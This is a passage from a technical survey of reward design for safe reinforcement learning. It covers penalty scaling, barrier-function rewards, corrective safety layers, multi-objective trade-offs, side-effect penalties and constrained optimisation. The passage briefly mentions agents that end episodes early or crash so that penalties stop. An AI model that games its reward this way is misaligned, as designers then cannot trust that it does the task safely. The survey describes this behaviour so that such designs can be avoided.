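is enough, where r_max is the largest reward for one step. The most an agent can ever collect is r_max/(1 − γ). A policy that always takes the same action in the same state either reaches an unsafe state within n steps or never does. Dividing by γⁿ makes the penalty large enough to outweigh all possible rewards even if it comes at the last of those steps. The theorem also provides a test: if the best return with this penalty is negative, no safe policy exists.

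The penalty grows very quickly with the number of states. A fixed 9 × 9 map with four directions per cell has up to 324 states, which gives a penalty of about 2,600 for γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1. With 1,000 states, the penalty is about 2.3 million. If moves don't always have the intended result, Miller and colleagues also divide by the probability of the least likely path of n steps, which makes the penalty even larger.

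Penalties of this size leave the right policy optimal but can stop the agent from finding it. Suppose an agent that tries to cross the gap in the lava falls in with probability q and otherwise gets a return of about 0.87, while staying away returns 0. With a penalty of P, crossing is worthwhile only if q is below 0.87/(P + 0.87). This limit is 47% for a penalty of 1, 8% for 10, and 0.03% for 2,600. A half-trained agent falls in far more often than that, so it learns to avoid the gap and gets no practice at crossing. Rescaling rewards by their spread makes the problem worse, because a penalty of 2,600 then shrinks the goal's reward of 1 to almost nothing.

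*ROSARL* measured this trade-off on a small lava grid where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced by random ones. It compared penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. One remedy is to start with a small penalty and adjust it during training.

Another option is to reward the agent for staying alive. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to correct another controller's commands and penalises it for safety violations. It adds rewards to stop the agent from ending episodes early to escape future penalties. These rewards need the same care as any other per-step bonus.

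### Rewards modelled on barrier functions

A penalty based on distance treats a robot that is moving towards a wall the same as one that is moving away from it. Control engineers deal with this using barrier functions. A barrier function h is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative outside it. The system stays safe if

(rate of change of h) + k × h ≥ 0

at every moment, for some positive constant k. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary, it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

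Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, use the left-hand side of this condition as a shaping reward. For a joint whose angle x should stay between −1 and 1, one of their choices is h = 1 − x². If the joint moves at velocity v and k is 1, the reward is

1 − x² − 2xv

In the middle of the joint's range, the reward is 1 at any speed. At x = 0.9, it is −0.71 when the joint moves outwards at 0.5 and 1.09 when it moves inwards at the same speed. The reward becomes negative at outward speeds above 0.75 when x = 0.5 and above about 0.11 when x = 0.9. The other choice of reward uses exponentials. It is almost flat inside the range and drops steeply near the limits, which leaves the joint freer to move.

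The first part of this reward, the change in h per unit of time, is close to a potential-based reward without the discount factor, so it has little effect on which policy is best. The second part, k × h, changes the best policy because the agent collects it for as long as the joint stays well inside its range.

The safety condition also has to hold at every moment, but an agent that maximises total reward can reach a high total even if the condition sometimes fails. Nilaksh and colleagues state that their reward does not guarantee safety or make training safe.

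Their results are mainly about efficiency. On a simulated humanoid, the exponential version reached its final speed 1.56 times faster than the standard reward and used about half the energy for the same kinetic energy. Across their simulated tasks, learning was 1.4 to 2.8 times faster. They chose the parameters of the new reward by searching over many values, which may account for some of the advantage.

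They also trained policies in simulation for a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, and ran them on the real machine. The policy with the barrier reward followed commands without falling after 2,500 episodes of training. The policy with the standard reward moved unsteadily and fell, even after training for twice as long. The result is encouraging, but it rests on sample runs, and the barrier covered only joint angles. Lower energy use and smoother movement are good for the motors, but they do not show how often the robot would exceed a safety limit.

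### Correcting the action instead

Penalties have a basic drawback during training, because an agent has to experience them to learn from them. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoided this by adding a layer that changes unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. The layer uses a simple model of how each action affects a measured quantity, such as the distance to a wall:

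next value ≈ current value + g × action

A small neural network learns g for each state. If the predicted value exceeds the limit, the layer makes the smallest change to the action that brings the predicted value back within the limit. For example, suppose a ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The policy proposes a velocity of 1, which would take the ball to 0.95, so the layer reduces the velocity to 0.5.

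Dalal and colleagues compared this layer with penalties in four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a moving target inside a box, and in the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. The agents without the layer received a penalty whenever they came within a certain distance of the boundary. The researchers tried six distances, with ten runs for each, and counted violations in a test episode after every training episode.

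With the layer, no run of any task had a violation. With penalties, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every distance, and no distance worked best across the tasks. Penalties helped the agents learn in the ball tasks but made matters worse in the spaceship tasks. The spaceship penalty was 1,000, the same as the reward for reaching the target, so a single step near a wall could cancel out a success. Hitting the wall ended the episode and stopped the penalties, which may have made crashing attractive.

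The comparison favours the layer in two ways. Dalal and colleagues varied the width of the penalty zone but tried only one penalty size per type of task. They also trained the layer's model beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which could end in violations. On a real machine, someone would have to collect this data safely, for example by setting the limits well inside the dangerous range.

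### When the corrector is switched off

A later study gave more favourable results for penalties. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents with and without several kinds of corrector, then tested them with the corrector on and off. In one task, a spacecraft had to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that increased with distance, from 0.2 m/s at the dock to about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres. The table gives results for PPO agents tested without a corrector, averaged over ten runs. The corrector used in training switched to a backup controller when the spacecraft was about to leave a known safe region.

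| Training | Docked successfully | Steps in violation per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 47% | 132 |
| Penalty for violations | 68% | 1.1 |
| Corrector | 83% | 155 |
| Corrector and penalty for needing it | 89% | 1.2 |

The penalty alone reduced violations by more than 99% but did not eliminate them. Agents trained with a corrector and no penalty docked more often, but they broke the speed limit as much as agents with no safety training. The corrector had kept them safe without giving them any reason to slow down on their own. When Hamilton and colleagues switched off another type of corrector, success fell from 92% to 34%.

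Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward generally matters more than safe exploration, but that depends on how the agent will operate. Dalal and colleagues counted violations with the corrective layer in place, while Hamilton and colleagues mainly tested how well an agent behaves without help. A penalty alone is not enough if every violation during training does damage, but the agent also needs a penalty if the corrector will be absent or might fail later. The reward also has to suit the algorithm. With soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages varied actions, the penalty again cut violations sharply, but the agents almost never docked.

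More recent studies support using correctors during training. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a corrector that simulates the consequences of an action kept violations at zero in two tasks over five runs each. Ordinary SAC agents accumulated violations until they had learned the task, and the corrected agents ended up performing just as well. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) compared nine ways of training groups of agents to avoid each other. Agents trained with a corrector did better on every measure than their counterparts that relied on the reward to keep them safe.

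Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to systems with more complex motion. They first train a backup policy to bring the system quickly to a small region around a resting point, and use a Lyapunov function to prove that a simple controller can keep it there. The main policy may take only actions that leave the backup policy able to reach this region. On a simulated vehicle and a quadrotor flying loops, the method achieved 100% safety and outperformed every method they compared it with. The guarantee assumes that the designer knows the equations of motion and that the program enforces the limits often enough.

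A corrector also needs the hazard's location while the agent is acting. The arm with the hidden pillars did not have this information, so a corrector based on distance to the pillars' surface could not have protected it. The proximity penalty needed the pillars' positions and radius only during training, when the simulator could supply them.

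## Adding up several objectives

A penalty for unsafe behaviour is one term in the total reward, and its weight determines how much task progress the agent should give up for safety. Designers often find this weight by trial and error. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, they keep the task and safety scores separate until they have seen which trade-offs are possible. This approach also explains why some compromises can't be reached by tuning the weight.

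### Vector rewards and the Pareto front

At each step of a multi-objective problem, the agent receives a vector reward, which is a list of numbers with one entry for each objective. Each objective's rewards add up separately, so every policy has one expected return for the task and another for safety.

Sometimes neither of two such vectors is better than the other. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Moving from one policy on the front to another with a different score improves at least one objective and worsens at least one other.

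Most learning algorithms need a single number to maximise. Scalarisation turns the vector into one, usually with a weighted sum:

G = w × G_task + (1 − w) × G_safety

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, warn that such combinations may oversimplify the problem. The weights are also hard to interpret because, as Li and colleagues point out, an objective measured on a large scale can dominate the sum even with a small weight. If the task score runs from 0 to 1,000 and the safety score from 0 to 10, the task contributes up to 20 points with a weight of 2%, while safety contributes at most 9.8 with a weight of 98%.

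People may not have a weight in mind. Some methods learn a reward by asking people which of two attempts is better, and researchers often discard the pairs that people cannot rank. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people call two attempts incomparable, for instance because one car was faster and the other safer, and learn a vector reward from all the answers. But they proved that with two or more objectives, every model that handles these answers sensibly makes the fitting problem non-convex, so an algorithm may settle on a fit that is not the best one.

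### A compromise that no weight makes best

Suppose a robot can follow one of three policies. The reckless policy scores 10 on the task and 0 on safety, the timid policy scores 0 on the task and 10 on safety, and the balanced policy scores 4 on both. No policy dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. The table shows their weighted sums for three weights.

| Policy | Scores (task, safety) | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
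|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | (10, 0) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Balanced | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Timid | (0, 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The balanced policy scores 4 at every weight. The other two score 10w and 10(1 − w), which add up to 10, so at least one of them scores 5 or more and no weight makes the balanced policy best. If a designer raises w from 0.49 to 0.51, the best policy switches from the timid one to the reckless one.

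On a graph of the two scores, the balanced policy lies below the straight line between the extremes. Maximizing a weighted sum can only find policies where the Pareto front bulges outwards, and here it curves inwards. A policy that scored 6 on both objectives would lie above the line and be best at w = 0.5.

### Tossing a coin between the extremes

The robot could also toss a coin before each episode and follow the reckless policy on heads and the timid one on tails. This mixed policy scores (5, 5) on average, which beats the balanced policy on both objectives. If random policies are allowed, then, the balanced policy is no longer on the Pareto front.

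The same thing happens in any task with finitely many states and actions. Li and colleagues show that the average returns of all policies, including random ones, fill a convex shape with flat sides, whose corners are the returns of deterministic policies. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that every policy on the Pareto front of such a shape maximises some weighted sum, so weighted sums miss none of the best trade-offs between average returns.

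However, an average can hide unsafe episodes. With the coin toss, half of all episodes score 0 on safety, while the balanced policy scores 4 every time. If a 0 means that the robot has hit someone, the perfectly safe episodes do not make up for it.

At w = 0.5, the reckless policy, the timid policy and every random mixture of them, including the coin toss, have a weighted sum of 5. An algorithm that maximises the sum may return any of these, but many algorithms return a deterministic policy, here either the reckless or the timid one.

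The choice between the coin toss and the balanced policy depends on whether the designer averages scores or utilities. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two criteria, both of which use a utility function to turn a vector of scores into one number. The first takes the utility of the average scores, and the second takes the average of each episode's utility. Suppose the utility is the lower of the two scores. Under the first criterion, the coin toss has a utility of 5 and the balanced policy 4. Under the second, the coin toss falls to 0, because one score is zero in every episode, and the balanced policy stays at 4. Vamplew and colleagues recommend the second criterion when the outcome of each episode matters, as it usually does for injuries.

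### Rules other than a weighted sum

A non-linear rule can pick the balanced policy. One common choice, Chebyshev scalarisation, starts from an ideal point that combines the best score on each objective, here (10, 10). It measures how far a policy falls short of this point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and keeps only the largest result. The policy with the smallest result is chosen. With equal weights, the result is 5 for both extremes and 3 for the balanced policy, so the balanced policy is chosen.

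Non-linear rules make learning harder, though, because Bellman's equation relies on adding up rewards, and the utility of a sum is no longer the sum of the utilities. Suppose the utility is again the lower score, and the agent reaches a state where it can choose between the two extremes. Both have a utility of 0, so it chooses at random. The average vector it learns for this state is (5, 5), which appears to have a utility of 5. One step earlier, the agent therefore prefers this state to a path worth (4, 4) and ends up with a utility of 0. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) study this kind of error, which they call value function interference, in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*.

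The best action may also depend on what has already happened in the episode. An agent meant to raise the lower of its two scores should work on safety when its safety score is lower and on the task when its task score is lower, even in the same state. Researchers solve this by adding the rewards received so far to the state. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out the overlooked consequence that the agent then needs its reward signal after training as well. This could rule out the method for a machine such as Hao's robot arm, whose proximity penalty came from distances available only in simulation.

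### Two treasures out of ten

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested how many policies on the front these rules can find. The first task was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine looks for one of ten treasures on a grid. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and more distant treasures are worth more, so the two objectives, time and treasure value, conflict. The front has ten policies, one for each treasure.

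The nearest treasure is worth 1 and takes one step to reach, the farthest is worth 124 and takes 19, and one in between is worth 50 and takes 14. A submarine that chose randomly between the nearest and the farthest, with suitable probabilities, could also average 14 steps while collecting about 90 on average. On a plot of value against steps, the treasure worth 50 therefore lies well below the straight line joining the nearest and farthest treasures.

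Shah and Jeewa trained Q-learning agents using the weighted sum and the Chebyshev rule, with 11 different weights for each method. They trained each agent for 400,000 steps and repeated the experiment ten times. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and learns many undominated policies at once. The last column of the table shows the hypervolume, which is the area of all score combinations that at least one of the policies matches or beats, measured from a fixed point with poor scores.

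| Method | Policies found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| True front | 10 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum found only the policies that reach the nearest and the farthest treasure. These two policies still achieved 97% of the maximum hypervolume, so a designer who looked only at this measure would hardly notice that all the compromises between them were missing.

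The Chebyshev rule can in principle select policies inside a dent in the Pareto front, but in practice it yielded only one more policy. Agents trained with either rule discovered other good policies during training and then lost them, so part of the failure comes from learning rather than from which policy the rule ranks highest.

In the second task, Four-Room, the agent collected three kinds of shapes, each a separate objective. This time the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev rule, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49. Shah and Jeewa tried 64 combinations of weights for each rule. Their results table lists 12 different policies for the weighted sum and 9 for the Chebyshev rule, but their discussion gives 14 and 11. By either count, most training runs either duplicated another run's policy or found none on the front. The two rules also led to entirely different sets of policies.

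Pareto Q-learning could not run on Four-Room, which has too many states for the table where the algorithm stores its estimates. The comparison covers only two small grids, and the first has a front known to be unfavourable to weighted sums. It confirms that the problem in the three-policy example affects trained agents, but it does not show how often real tasks have such dents.

### A potential for each objective

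Designers can also shape a vector reward. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that giving each objective its own potential leaves the Pareto front unchanged. For objective c, with potential Φ_c, the shaping rewards telescope as they do for a single reward:

V′_c(s₀) = V_c(s₀) − Φ_c(s₀)

Shaping lowers every policy's score on objective c by the same amount, so a policy that dominated another before shaping still dominates it. As with a single reward, the potentials must be zero in final states. Goodall and Belardinelli, for example, shape just one component, the safety cost.

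Designers can also take the weighted sum first and add one potential to the result. With fixed weights, the two methods can give the same reward, because a weighted sum of potentials is also a potential. Mannion and colleagues expect separate potentials to be more useful when the objectives are mostly unrelated, and a single potential to be more useful when the objectives are closely related or separate potentials are hard to design.

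Mannion and colleagues tested both methods on Deep Sea Treasure with 100 weights and 30 runs. A good potential, which led the submarine along the routes to the treasures, sped up learning. A poor one, which drew it towards a corner with no treasure, slowed learning down. In both cases the agents ended up with the same two treasures as agents without shaping. In a second version of the task, the researchers changed the treasures' values so that the front bulged outwards, and the agents learned all ten policies with or without shaping.

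With the good potential, agents in the original task passed through some of the compromise policies early in training, before settling on the extremes. Shaping can help an agent that maximizes a weighted sum visit a balanced policy, but it doesn't give the agent any reason to keep it. The hypervolume of the two extremes was only 66% of the maximum in this study but close to the maximum in Shah and Jeewa's, because Mannion and colleagues did not discount rewards and measured from a different reference point.

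The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the front, but shaping can still change which policy a designer chooses from it. Suppose a designer wants the policy whose lower score is highest, which is the balanced one in the three-policy example. Shaping the task component with a potential of 5 in the starting state reduces every task score by 5. The vectors become (5, 0), (−1, 4) and (−5, 10), with lower scores of 0, −1 and −5, so the designer would now choose the reckless policy. Vamplew and colleagues warn in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that shaping may not preserve the optimal policy under non-linear utility, and suggest treating the shaping reward as a separate objective. If every episode begins in the same state, setting the potential to zero there also solves the problem in this example.

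When several agents learn together, shaping can change the outcome even when the objectives are combined in a weighted sum. Mannion and colleagues simulated a group of ten electricity generators that had to meet demand at low cost and with low emissions. Nine agents each set the output of one generator, and the tenth made up the difference. The potentials encouraged the agents to run their generators all at high power, all at low power, or some at each. The table shows totals for 240,000 simulated hours after training, averaged over 30 runs.

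| Potential encourages | Cost (billion dollars) | Emissions (billion pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| no shaping | 28.2 | 4.06 |
| high power | 27.5 | 3.89 |
| a mixture | 28.0 | 3.82 |
| low power | 29.6 | 5.68 |

The potential function for low power raised emissions by 40%. The one for high power gave the lowest cost, and the mixture gave the lowest emissions. All of them leave the Nash equilibria unchanged, but they affect which joint policy the agents reach. Mannion and colleagues suggest using this effect deliberately to favour one objective. A potential function meant only to speed up learning could also unintentionally steer the agents towards a less safe outcome.

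### Several shaped copies of one task

Shaping can also turn one objective into several. In *Multi-Objectivization of Reinforcement Learning Problems by Reward Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2014) copied a task's reward several times and added a different potential to each copy. Every copy has the same optimal policies, so the Pareto front has one point and no trade-off is needed. The copies differ only in how quickly an agent learns from them, and one may help in parts of the task where another is misleading.

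A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine the copies, but its weights need tuning. *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence* (Brys, Nowé and colleagues, 2014) proposed a method that needs no weights. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each copy. Before each action, it finds the copy whose estimates distinguish most clearly between the available actions and uses that copy alone to choose.

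To measure this clarity, they used the numbers that made up each of the program's estimates. The program laid several overlapping grids over the states and added one number from each grid to get an estimate. If the numbers from most grids favour the same action, a statistical test gives a low p-value, and the method treats that copy as reliable. The test doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so a copy with large shaping rewards has no built-in advantage. But the test measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it may also favour a copy whose grids all share the same error.

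Brys and colleagues first tried the method on a task that already had two rewards. Four agents controlled the traffic lights at four crossings and received rewards for reducing delays and for letting more cars through. Policies that did well on one reward also did well on the other. Over 100 runs, the total delay was 3.8% lower with this method than with the delay reward alone, and 1.1% lower than with a carefully tuned weighted sum. By the end of training, the average delay was between 38.6 and 38.9 seconds for all three. The main benefits were slightly faster learning and no weights to tune.

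The second task did use shaped copies. Two predators hunted a prey on a 20 × 20 grid, with one potential for getting close to the prey, one for surrounding it and one for keeping the predators apart. Brys and colleagues report significant improvements over the alternatives here too.

The copies cannot make an unsafe task safe because they all share its optimal policies. To make it safe, the designer has to add an objective that conflicts with the task.

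### Side effects as a second objective

A safety objective usually requires someone to list what the agent must not do. A robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, but the designer may not have thought of the vase. Some researchers therefore try to penalise any unnecessary change to the environment.

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) gave the agent a second reward based on a potential that the program calculates from the observed state. Suppose the potential is 0 when a vase is in place and −1 when it is not. Without discounting, an agent that moves the vase aside loses 1 and regains it by returning the vase, while an agent that breaks the vase loses 1 permanently.

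This works only if the final potential is not zero. If it were zero, the agent would get its lost point back at the end of the episode and face no net penalty for breaking the vase. The leftover term that breaks policy invariance in ordinary shaping penalises lasting damage here.

Vamplew and colleagues compared their agents with an ordinary Q-learning agent in several small environments. In each one, the agent trained on an incomplete reward, and a separate hidden score measured whether it behaved as intended. Their agents used rules that ranked the objectives by priority instead of combining them in a weighted sum. These rules were sensitive to noise in the value estimates. If two actions are equally safe but a small error makes one look slightly safer, an agent that gives safety strict priority will choose that one, even if the other is better for the task.

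Penalising every change also penalises the changes that are the purpose of the task and those that happen without the agent. For example, an agent that loses reward when a person eats their lunch has a reason to stop them.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, deal with both problems by asking what the agent could still do afterwards. A broken vase matters because someone may later want flowers in it. Their method adds a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state:

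r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) γ^Nᵢ(s)

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from state s. If Nᵢ(s) is random, the formula uses the average of γ^Nᵢ. A task that has become impossible adds nothing. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that, and β sets the weight of the future tasks.

Suppose there are ten equally likely future tasks, each five steps away, and four of them need the vase. With γ = 0.99, the sum at the end is 0.95 if the vase is intact and 0.57 if it is broken. Suppose also that the current task is worth 1 and going around the vase takes two extra steps. Ignoring the smaller rewards along the way, the detour is worthwhile once β is above about 0.06.

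In this form, the agent still has a reason to take away the person's lunch, because future tasks might involve the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. If the real agent would need n steps for a future task and the imaginary one n′, the reward uses γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. The agent gains nothing by preserving a task that would have become impossible anyway. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in environments without chance events, this removes any incentive to interfere.

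They tested the method on small grids. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person, and the agent can interfere by pushing it off. In Vase, the shortest path goes through a vase. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of the way, either to the side or into a corner, where it gets stuck. The last two grids contain two or three boxes and the same number of coins to collect. The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode at the end of training.

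| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| future tasks, with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| the same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

An older idea is to reward the agent for being able to return to the start. This fails when the task itself requires a permanent change, such as collecting a coin, because the agent has then already lost the reward and further damage doesn't reduce it any more. Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent to a cook making an omelette who, after breaking an egg, receives no extra penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

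The exact version of the future-task reward avoided every side effect but ran out of memory on the grid with three boxes. The neural network approximation could handle that grid, but it left about one side effect per episode. That is a third as many as without the added reward, but too many if anything in the environment is fragile. More realistic environments would need such an approximation, so the perfect scores on the small grids are little evidence of how well the reward would work there.

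The starting point for the comparison also matters. Some earlier methods compare the agent's action with doing nothing from the previous step onwards. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and wind will break a vase if the door stays open. These methods penalise opening the door, but once it is open, the broken vase counts as the default outcome and the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare with doing nothing from the start, when the door was still shut, so the agent has a reason to close it.

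Krakovna and colleagues leave open how designers should choose the default policy, which the method still requires. "Doing nothing" is easy to define on a grid, but for a car on a motorway it could mean that the car stops steering. Their experiments also treat all future states as equally likely goals, so the method may protect things nobody cares about as strongly as things that matter. They suggest learning from people which future tasks are likely.

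Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest weight β that still let the agent complete its task, which favours safety as far as the task allows. But as with any weighted sum, if the best compromise lies in a non-convex part of the Pareto front, no value of β will make it optimal.

Like other penalties, the added reward doesn't prevent damage until the agent has learned from it. Krakovna and colleagues' agents started by acting entirely at random and trained for at least 50,000 episodes, so training them the same way outside a simulation would break many vases.

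## Priorities and limits in place of weights

When safety is a weighted term in the reward, enough task reward can outweigh a harm. If a collision subtracts 10 and a delivery adds 1, a robot that can make eleven extra deliveries by accepting one more collision gets a higher return by accepting it. A larger weight increases the number of deliveries needed to offset a collision but doesn't remove the tradeoff. Designers who think that no number of deliveries justifies a collision can rank the objectives instead, or set a limit on harm and let the agent pursue the task within it.

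### Safety first, task second

Lexicographic learning ranks objectives the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that maximise the first objective and use the second only to choose among the policies that do best on the first. In the earlier example, the reckless, balanced and timid policies have task and safety scores of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If safety comes first, the agent should choose the timid policy, even if the reckless one scored a million on the task.

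In the simplest version, the agent learns one Q-function for safety and another for the task. In each state it discards every action whose safety value is more than a tolerance τ below the best, then takes the remaining action with the highest task value. Suppose three actions have safety values of −0.10, −0.11 and −0.50 and task values of 2, 5 and 9. With τ = 0.02, the agent discards the third action and takes the second. With τ = 0.005, it takes the first and gives up 3 units of task value for a safety difference of 0.01, which may be only estimation error.

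Skalse and colleagues proved that this version converges to the right policy in finite tasks, under conditions that are hard to meet. The tolerance must be smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, which designers rarely know. With a larger tolerance, the agent may give up τ at every step, so the final policy's safety return can fall short of the best by up to τ/(1 − γ), which is 2 for τ = 0.02 and γ = 0.99. The agent must also take every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. The proof therefore does not show that training is safe, and Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms do not guarantee this.

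They tested three versions on three simulated tasks, with ten runs each, against three methods that put limits on cost or reward:

- In a pole-balancing task where the cart had to stay inside a safe region, all the lexicographic agents learned fairly safe policies. The one with Q-functions earned about as much reward as agents trained without any safety objective. The other two, which adjust the policy directly, reduced the cost further and earned less.
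- On a large grid with unsafe squares, where one move in ten went in a random direction, the agent with Q-functions was the safest of all and earned no reward. The other two were about as safe as most of the competing methods and earned the most.
- At a busy road junction, every method collided about as often as an agent acting at random, though the agents did learn to reach their destination more often.

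A strict ranking encourages the grid result. When moves can go astray, every trip past the unsafe squares carries some risk, so an agent that stays put does well on the first objective. Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as failing gracefully, since the agents improved on the second objective when the first proved too hard. That is a poor way for a car to fail, because a designer who ranks safety first would probably prefer a car that stays parked if it can't learn to avoid collisions.

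Ranking does have one clear advantage over a limit, because the designer doesn't need to know beforehand how much safety is achievable.

### A ranking inside a potential

Lexicographic learning needs its own algorithms. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, put the ranking into a potential instead, so that designers can use it with any algorithm. The designer sorts the requirements into safety, target and comfort. For a model car on a track, the safety requirement is not to hit the walls and the target is to complete a lap. The five comfort requirements include staying near the centre and steering smoothly. Each requirement φ has a score r(φ, s) between 0 and 1. A safety score is 1 if the car meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't, while the other scores rise gradually. The potential multiplies each score by the scores of everything ranked above it:

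Ψ(s) = Σ_φ r(φ, s) × ∏ r(φ′, s), with the product over all φ′ ranked above φ

For the car, with safety score S, lap progress T and comfort scores C₁ to C₅, this becomes

Ψ = S + S × T + S × T × (C₁ + … + C₅)

Halfway round the track, with every comfort score at 0.8, the potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. If the car hits a wall, S drops to 0, and so do the other terms. Comfort adds little to the potential at the start of the lap, when T is small.

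In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) had used the same kind of potential for target and comfort only, and handled safety by limiting the expected cost of violations. They state that the best policy within those limits remains optimal under the shaping. This follows from the telescoping sum. The shaping doesn't change the costs, so the same policies meet the limits, and it shifts all their returns by the same amount.

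The proof needs the usual condition that the potential is zero in final states, and this condition determines whether the designer's ranking can change which policy is optimal. Suppose a fast driving style completes the lap in 90% of episodes and crashes in the rest, while a careful style completes it in 85% and otherwise runs out of time halfway, without crashing. The task reward is 1 for a completed lap and 0 otherwise, so the fast style earns 0.90 on average and the careful style 0.85. If the final potential is zero, shaping cannot change that order, even though the designer ranked safety first.

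If final states keep their ordinary potential, the shaping adds 0 for a crash, 3.5 for a safe half lap and 6 for a full lap, minus a constant. The careful style then scores higher, about 6.48 to 6.30. But the shaping has changed the best policy by penalizing crashes.

The method works well as a guide to learning. Berducci and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to walking on two legs, with ten runs per task and 50 test episodes per run. The method's success rate was within 5% of the best method's on every task, level with rewards that experts had written by hand. Weighted sums of the same requirements did well on some tasks but poorly on harder ones such as the two-legged walker. Two methods that turned the requirements into a single logical formula produced policies that either rushed unsafely towards the target or never reached it.

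Adding the comfort requirements made the agents' behaviour more comfortable on all the tasks. The task reward ignores comfort, so this gain must have come from how the agents learned or from potentials left over in final states. Berducci and colleagues also ran trained policies on physical one-tenth-scale cars, which completed a lap and followed another car at a comfortable distance. The tests covered up to seven requirements per task, but a real car may have to satisfy more than 200 rules.

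### From a limit to a penalty

A constrained Markov decision process keeps safety out of the reward altogether. Each step has a reward r and a cost c, and the aim is to maximise the expected return J_R while keeping the expected total cost J_C at or below a limit d. The standard way to solve it combines the two in a Lagrangian, with a multiplier λ that cannot be negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

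If a policy exceeds the limit, increasing λ lowers L without bound. If it stays within the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R. The policy with the highest minimum of L over λ is therefore the one with the highest J_R among policies within the limit.

Algorithms approach this by alternating between the policy and the multiplier. While λ is fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent only has to maximise

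J_R − λJ_C = E[ Σ γᵗ(rₜ − λcₜ) ]

This is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, which makes the multiplier a penalty weight. (The formula discounts costs like rewards.) The program then compares the measured cost with the limit and moves the multiplier by a small step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

With a limit of 5, a multiplier of 1 and η = 0.1, a measured cost of 8 raises the multiplier to 1.3. If the cost then falls to 3, the multiplier drops to 1.1. The designer sets the cost limit, and training adjusts the penalty to try to meet it.

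The designer can also fix the weight and penalise only the excess over the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that with smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, this usually matches the original problem exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. Suppose each unit of excess cost x brings 2 units of return and the penalty is ρx². The agent then maximises 2x − ρx², so it exceeds the limit by 1/ρ for any finite weight ρ. Large weights also make training noisier and the agent overcautious.

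### A penalty adjusted during training

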